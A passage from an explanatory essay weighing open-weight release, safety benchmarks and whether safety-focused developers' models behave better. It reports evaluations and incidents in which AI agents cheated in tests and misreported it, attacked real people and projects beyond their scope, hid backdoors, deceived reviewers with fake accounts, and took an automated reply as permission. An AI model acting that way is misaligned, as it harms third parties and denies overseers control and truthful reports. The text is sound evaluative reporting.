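The evidence for Byrnes's claim is indirect, because no system of this kind is close to human ability. Reinforcement learning did make language models cheat more in several of the experiments above, as Byrnes would expect. However, those models had all started by imitating text, so we can't infer from them how a system that never imitated anyone would behave. Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest that habits learned from text are a weak protection, since a modest number of bad examples could override them.

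LeCun and Byrnes both have in mind a system that learns a model of the world and searches for plans that score well. They disagree about whether people can write objectives that keep their intended meaning when a very capable system searches for the best way to satisfy them. A strict checker was enough to stop cheating on puzzles about trains, where the researchers could state exactly what counted as a rule. It would be much harder to write a checker that could tell whether a system had treated people well.

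## Does releasing a model's weights change the balance?

Anyone who has a model's weights, or trained parameters, can train it further and change its behavior. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model, so the same model can pose very different risks depending on whether its weights are public.

### One model, two risk profiles

When a company keeps the weights private, customers send requests to its computers and get answers. The company can watch for misuse, refuse requests, and ban customers. These measures are imperfect. A filter, for example, often can't distinguish a criminal looking for software flaws from an employee whose job is to find them. But when a safeguard fails, the company can repair it or withdraw the model.

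With open weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also remove its refusals, and some share the altered versions online. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics, explains in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that this makes a model more willing to answer but no more capable. Sometimes no alteration is needed. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models for its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards hardly interfered. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, is a more durable safeguard. It would be hard to do for hacking, because knowing how to fix a flaw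 usually means knowing how to exploit it.

Nobody can recall an open model either. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals find a way to make $10,000 a day using a model. If the model is closed and its developer notices and stops them after two weeks, the loss is $140,000. If the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version, but the criminals will keep the old one. If they use it for two years before better defences make it useless, the loss is $7.3 million.

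Publishing a model's weights mainly increases the risk of misuse. For some other dangers, the form of release matters much less. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were copies of an unreleased model.

### What people gain from open weights

Outside researchers need open models for many experiments. Golechha and colleagues, for example, used them to recreate Anthropic's study of cheating. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. But they also point out that researchers can't identify a model's training data from its weights, and they need that information to trace the source of a bias.

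Open models also help with privacy and cost. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models. That is Revolut's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the code was as good. Low prices help criminals too. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

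The political argument for open weights is that a few companies shouldn't decide alone what AI will and won't do. Anyone can adapt an open model to a neglected language or a different view of acceptable behaviour, and a small firm can build on it without paying for the original training. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of that training at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 models. Canada's 2026 AI strategy, as described in Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), presents open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open weights do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

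Most of these benefits don't depend on a model having dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to summarise doctors' notes doesn't need a model that can break into a browser. Computer security is an exception. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and an executive quoted by Cybernews says the company relied on open models because it couldn't get access to frontier models that were capable enough.

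### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, who include both authors of *AI as Normal Technology*, wanted to know how much risk open models add to what already exists. They set out six steps for answering this about any one kind of misuse. When they checked seven earlier studies against the steps, six were incomplete. They then worked through the steps themselves for one part of cyberattack, the use of AI to find flaws in software:

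1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here, a lone hacker, a small group or a government uses AI to search for flaws automatically.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them. They also had "fuzzers", tools that feed a program strange inputs until it crashes.
3. Describe the existing defences. Careful organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
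4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance towards attack.

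"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in early 2024 that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, where attackers might use them to find software vulnerabilities. The same analysis found a substantial added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already harmed many people and good defences were scarce.

The estimated risk of releasing a model's weights also depends on the alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without a certain model, 110 if its developer released it with closed access, and 150 if the weights were public. Open release adds 50 attacks a year compared with no release, but 40 compared with closed access. If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another may add almost none. The first developer to publish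 a model with a new dangerous ability therefore adds most of the risk. Later developers can truthfully say that they add little, which encourages companies to base their safeguards on what competitors do.

Kapoor and colleagues say the procedure can't determine whether to release a model. It covers only threats people have already thought of, and it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of keeping a model closed.

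### Cyberattack in 2026

The finding of low risk is now out of date, mostly because the evidence at the fourth step has changed. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get the model to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence that hackers are interested in the model, but not that they have done any damage with it.

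A test of its successor, GLM-5.3, is more worrying. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix, and work out where the flaw is, before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. The attacks could read a file on the computer of someone who had merely visited a web page. They also relied on a flaw that was not yet public, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed on 27 October after a warning. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

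Skilled people could already turn a fix into an attack. GLM-5.3 makes this faster and probably lets more people do it, though Epoch's researchers built the environment it worked in, which a beginner might not manage. The test also had no real victims. But the marginal risk no longer seems "low" when a model does this for $1,000 and anyone can download it and remove its refusals.

Defence has improved as well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is exceptionally good at hacking, which it had given to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits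 both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their results for the increase. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

### How long the head start lasts

These defenders had a powerful closed model before attackers had a comparable open one. Researchers measure how long such a head start lasts by finding an earlier closed model that scores about the same as a new open one and counting the months between the two releases. On an index that combines many tests of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated three months.

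For cyberattack, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks have no defenders.

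In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. This estimate used different tests from AISI's, so the two figures don't show that the lag has grown. An average can also hide sudden jumps. In August, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, then the best open model at offensive cyber tasks, was far behind the leading American models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same month. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on part of Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for the four-month-old Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

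A lag of several months lets defenders find and patch many flaws before criminals have equally good tools without safeguards. But a patch protects only those who install it. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Most organisations take longer than that just to meet about approving a patch. Experts told Axios that attackers will be automating for the next two to three years before defenders see gains from AI.

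Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, is more hopeful and argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The critic seems right about hospitals, at least for now. Delangue's argument works best for organisations with the staff to update quickly, and many of the most vulnerable lack such staff.

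The danger from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. If closed models keep improving, open models will reach each new level a few months later, and nobody can take them back if releasing them turns out to have been a mistake. Being unable to undo a release matters a great deal when the odds of harm are unknown.

One compromise is to delay the release of the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to discover what a model can do, but most hospitals need longer to prepare. A delay of several months would affect most users little, because they could keep using the previous open model. It would do more harm to defenders who can't get a strong closed model, as Hugging Face couldn't in July, so the developer should give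 them supervised access during the delay.

### Who benefits from the warnings?

Companies that sell access to closed models lose business to cheaper open ones, so warnings about open models may serve their interests. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls to slow down frontier AI came at a "very suspicious" time, just as Chinese open models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that the leading companies could form a "safety cartel". The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects when leaders of closed labs call their open competitors inherently risky.

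Publishing a model's weights removes some safeguards by definition, but how much risk that adds depends on what the model can do and how well people can defend against it. An open model that only transcribes speech adds very little risk. Some warnings therefore go too far, such as the statement by Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive quoted by Cybernews, that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

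However, a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, as Tom's Hardware also points out. Loke and von Thun accept that many of the concerns are genuine. Supporters of open weights have commercial motives too. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Meta earns its money from advertising and can undercut its rivals by giving models away.

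It makes more sense to check claims from people who have something to gain than to dismiss them. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built an attack that could read files through a browser, and four weeks later Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, published a similar result. But on Epoch's broader set of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, a larger gap than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview suggests.

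## Do models from safety-focused developers behave more safely?

Anthropic calls itself an AI safety company, and some people choose its Claude models because they expect them to be safer than its rivals' models. Other developers also publish safety research, but Anthropic presents safety as its distinguishing purpose, so its models are a good test of whether a developer's stated focus on safety is related to how its models behave. A company can be sincere about safety and still train a model that breaks rules, so people have to test the models themselves.

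### What a fair comparison needs

The models being compared should be about equally capable, because ability affects how much harm a badly behaved model can do. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden attack in 30 per cent of runs. If the stronger model's attempts succeed nine times in ten and the weaker model's only once in five, the tester will record completed attacks in 27 per cent of the stronger model's runs and 6 per cent of the weaker one's. The weaker model will look much better behaved, even though it attempted the attack just as often. Counting attempts as well as successes helps, but a weak model may be unable to devise an attack that a strong one would try.

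Both models should also get the same tasks, instructions, tools and time. Someone with no stake in the result should run the test, because a developer can favour tests that its model does well on, even without meaning to. It may also have trained the model on similar tests.

Testers should try each model with its safeguards off, to learn what the model itself tends to do, and again with them on, to learn what a customer is likely to encounter. A model could do badly in the first test and well in the second if its developer had built good filters around it.

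Testers also need to check whether the model has detected the test. One that has may behave unusually well, or it may treat targets as part of a simulation and attack ones it would otherwise leave alone. One way to check is to vary the evidence that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Developers often support their safety claims with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but a better score may only mean that the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. The term means presenting ordinary capability gains or public relations as progress on safety.

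They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled scores, each multiplied by that test's weight. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation across all 12. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, while a very small version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

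The last step was to rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation without ties is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). It is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if the rankings of five models differed only in the order of the second and third, Σ*d*² would be 2 and the correlation would be 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

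Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, including two common measures of "alignment" with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in a conversation, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The average correlation between two tests of ability was 67.5 per cent, so the alignment benchmarks were about as closely related to general ability as the tests of ability were to one another. The alignment benchmarks' correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same as their correlations with capability, so a company could probably have raised both scores by training a larger model.

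A model that gives fewer wrong drug doses because it knows more medicine is still safer for patients. But a rival with an equally capable model would probably get the same benefit, so the score is weak evidence about the developer's work on safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The benchmark may measure something that has little to do with either ability or safety.

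Their method suggests that it is better to compare each model's safety with that of models of similar ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of capability usually comes with five more points on a safety test. Model A scores 4 for capability and 80 for safety, while Model B scores 2 and 75. We would expect A to lead by ten points on safety, but it leads by only five. B is therefore safer for its level of ability, although a buyer who cares only about the safety score might still choose A.

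### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published results that favoured their rival, even though they had a stake in the outcome.

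Anthropic concluded that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, and so made few false claims. OpenAI's models answered more but also got more wrong.

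Which developer's models looked safer depended on the behaviour tested and, in Anthropic's tests, on which OpenAI model it used. Even the refusals are hard to score, because a doctor may prefer no answer to a false one but gets little help from a model that refuses most questions. The exercise gave little support to the idea that the safety-focused company's models were safer in general, and both companies have since replaced the models involved.

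### How often models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a more independent comparison in 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find hidden data in a simulated computer system. Breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task counted as cheating. A language model read the record of each run and flagged any attempt to cheat. AISI had first checked this model's judgement against examples that people had identified.

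All five models tried to cheat, but Anthropic's did so less often. The rates, over 475 runs each, appear in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |

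The average for Anthropic's two models is about a third lower than the average for OpenAI's three. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if every run were independent. But runs on similar tasks tend to go wrong in similar ways, which makes the result less certain.

The monitor may also have missed more cheating by some models than by others. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote out its reasoning for the step where it cheated. Asking the models afterwards was no substitute, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

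AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and it suggests that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. This is encouraging for anyone who wants safety tests that measure something other than ability. But AISI tested only five models, too few to establish a correlation, and used a different kind of test, so its result neither confirms nor overturns Ren and colleagues' findings. Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, so a proper check would require repeating their calculations with current models and benchmarks.

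### The 122 runs of July 2026

A week after AISI published its cheating results, it discovered that a newer Anthropic model had behaved much worse. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with access to the open internet and without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

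In the worst case, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It wrongly believed the project would give it a way into the simulated network. It hid the malicious code alongside a genuine bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was dangerous, it denied this and rewrote the record of its changes, then used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

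Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in 3 per cent. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that AISI did not name them.

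If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally inclined to misbehave and every run were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there. The Hacker News also points out that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

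AISI's instructions were also partly to blame. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. This can't explain all the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs where agents had what they needed to solve the task properly.

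Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the incident from a particular point with several models. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of its replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Starting every model from the same point removes much of the doubt about whether conditions were equal. However, the other models had to continue work that Mythos 5 had begun, and one situation can't show how a model behaves in general.

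AISI also checked whether Mythos 5 would stop if told the target was real. It gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the model attacked just as often. It often agreed that an attack would do harm, then went ahead after reasoning its way to the false conclusion that the target was simulated. This makes it hard to excuse the behaviour as an honest mistake about a test.

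### Why tests of GPT-6 Astra disagree

Two tests can give opposite results even for models from one developer. In September 2026 AISI tested three OpenAI models in a simulation of the internet, again without the filters. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

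OpenAI had found the reverse. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks, without its product safeguards, to see whether they would go beyond the authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the less flattering independent results, though OpenAI's longer safety document included them.

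The results probably disagree partly because the tests gave Astra different ways to misbehave. OpenAI built its scope test around lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, so it knew which failure to look for and may have trained Astra to avoid it. AISI tested for other kinds of misbehaviour. A model can learn to avoid a known failure without learning to respect limits in general. AISI says that past incidents are useful for designing tests, but that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem.

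Astra is also more capable than Sol. In a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Some of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent could therefore reflect skill at finishing an attack, as in the example of two equally willing models. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities of all kinds more often, not just complete attacks.

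The instructions mattered too. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions were not the only cause.

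AISI thinks the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI's result of zero doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that breaks the rules in 3 per cent of runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 independent runs without breaking them.

Both sets of results could accurately describe what happened in their own tests. AISI's results deserve more weight in deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on open-source software, because AISI is an outside body and found misconduct in that kind of work. OpenAI's finding that Astra is less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions may be more relevant to ordinary office tasks, though outsiders should check it.

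### Break-ins that developers disclosed

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during its own tests:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the site from which programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
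- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the three incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions and had pursued their task recklessly.

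Some models behaved worse than others. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission.

Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which is available to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That is reassuring for most customers, but less so for the selected organisations that use Mythos 5, which, according to iTnews, doesn't have those filters.

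Other developers have reported problems too. Kumari mentions a similar incident during testing of Meta's Muse Spark. The Indian Express lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among developers that have disclosed "rogue or undesired behaviour" by agents, which covers more than break-ins. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to Help Net Security.

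We can't tell whose models are safest by counting these incidents, because the count depends on how many risky tests a company runs and how thoroughly it searches for incidents. A company that never searched could truthfully report that it knew of none. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the incident with Opus 4.6. A later search of roughly 481 million records found that incident again and no others as serious.

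Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests, and its models break into a real system in ten of them (0.1 per cent). The developer finds nine of those break-ins. Another developer runs 2,000 tests, its models break in during eight of them (0.4 per cent), and it finds four. The first developer reports more than twice as many break-ins, although its models are only a quarter as likely to commit one. Ranking companies by the number of break-ins they report would also give them a reason to stop looking for break-ins.

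Some of the largest measured differences are between models from the same company. Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models AISI compared, yet Mythos 5 went on to attack a real open-source project. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30 per cent of the time. These tests differ too much to compare the percentages directly. But a customer who had trusted Mythos 5 because of its developer's reputation or Mythos Preview's good results would have been badly mistaken. Anthropic's own tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

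## Does a safety-focused company lower the total risk?

A safety-focused company's effect on total risk depends on how it influences its rivals as well as on how its own models behave. It could build the best-behaved models in the industry and still make the world more dangerous. If Anthropic had never existed, one fewer company would be trying to build the most powerful AI, and the others might be moving more slowly, though they might also be taking less care.

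### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to start a company that would put safety first. They have long argued that they can't do this without building advanced models themselves, partly because safety research requires such models. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a project to give a version of Claude a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. To find out, they needed a model that was good at deceiving people, and results from a weak model might not apply to a strong one.

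Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the rest. In a reply to a critic, which Zvi reproduced in October 2026, he says this works far better when the company is at the frontier. A frontier company probably also has more influence on the law, because when it accepts a rule, its competitors find it harder to claim that nobody could comply.

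But a new competitor also brings money and talent into the race and gives the others a reason to release models sooner. It may also make the race look respectable. Liron Shapira, a commentator quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), calls this "tractability washing", meaning that if even the people most worried about AI are building it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a company that improves on the best closed models probably also brings forward the date when anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

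Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company more careful, or just more capable. One early episode supports Anthropic's view that restraint by a single company achieves little. Anthropic finished a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

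### Adding up the risk

Suppose two companies are developing powerful AI, and each has a 4 per cent chance (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, meaning that a disaster at one company does not change the chance of one at the other, then the chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2 per cent. The total risk is therefore 7.8 per cent.

Now a third company joins them. It is twice as careful, with a risk of 2 per cent. The chance that all three avoid catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 90.3 per cent, so the total risk rises to 9.7 per cent. The safest company in the industry has made the world less safe. But the result changes if the newcomer affects its rivals:

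| What the third company does | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters | 4% | 7.8% |
| Enters and changes nothing else | 4% | 9.7% |
| Enters and makes both rivals more careful | 3% | 7.8% |
| Enters and makes both rivals hurry | 5% | 11.6% |
| Takes the place of one rival | 4% | 5.9% |

The newcomer must cut each rival's risk by about a quarter to offset its own. If it cuts their risk by only a tenth, the total risk is 8.9 per cent, which is still higher than if it had stayed out. Setting a good example reduces the total more when there are more companies to follow it. With five rivals at 4 per cent, the newcomer would offset its own risk if each rival's risk fell to about 3.6 per cent.

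Real risks are unlikely to be independent. If all the companies rely on the same method, they may succeed or fail together depending on whether it has a fatal flaw, and a third company would then add little risk. If their systems could make one another more dangerous, a third company would add more risk than the table shows.

Anthropic has taken customers from OpenAI, Google and others but hasn't replaced any of them, so the most favourable row in the table doesn't apply. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much lower its own risk is than theirs, and on how much more careful it has made them.

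### How much more careful is Anthropic?

One of the broadest comparisons of companies' precautions is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators that ranged from tests for dangerous abilities to policies on whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades.

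On a scale where an A+ is 4.3 and a C is 2, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth with 1.32, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

Anthropic leads mainly because of its grades in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI a C, and openness, where it got a B+ and OpenAI a B-. In "existential safety", which covers research and plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". So the panel saw no clear difference between Anthropic and OpenAI on the kind of risk that the calculation covers. If the third company in the example were no safer than the other two, the total risk would be 11.5 per cent.

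The institute admits that it has to take companies' public statements as true and often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. This favours companies that publish a lot, such as Anthropic. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which may explain some of its low score. The evidence also predates the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. Nobody knows how to convert a score of 2.66 into a probability of catastrophe.

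Some critics think the emphasis on catastrophe is a mistake. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's policies have neglected harm from today's chatbots, such as ordinary errors. The panel did give Anthropic its highest grade for current harms, a B-, but that grade depends heavily on benchmark scores, which the Future of Life Institute says probably understate the harm.

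Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks from its own models and has let METR review them. According to Zvi's one-line summary of a review in October 2026, METR questioned the methods but agreed that the risk was low. An outside review is better evidence than a company's own assessment, but this one covers Anthropic's current models, and most of the worry is about the ones it hopes to build next.

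### Did the rest of the industry follow?

The best evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals is the spread of safety frameworks, in which a developer lists the abilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will require for each. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

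Anthropic can't take all the credit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments got 16 companies to promise to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI has so far only made a promise, but a race to the top requires this kind of response.

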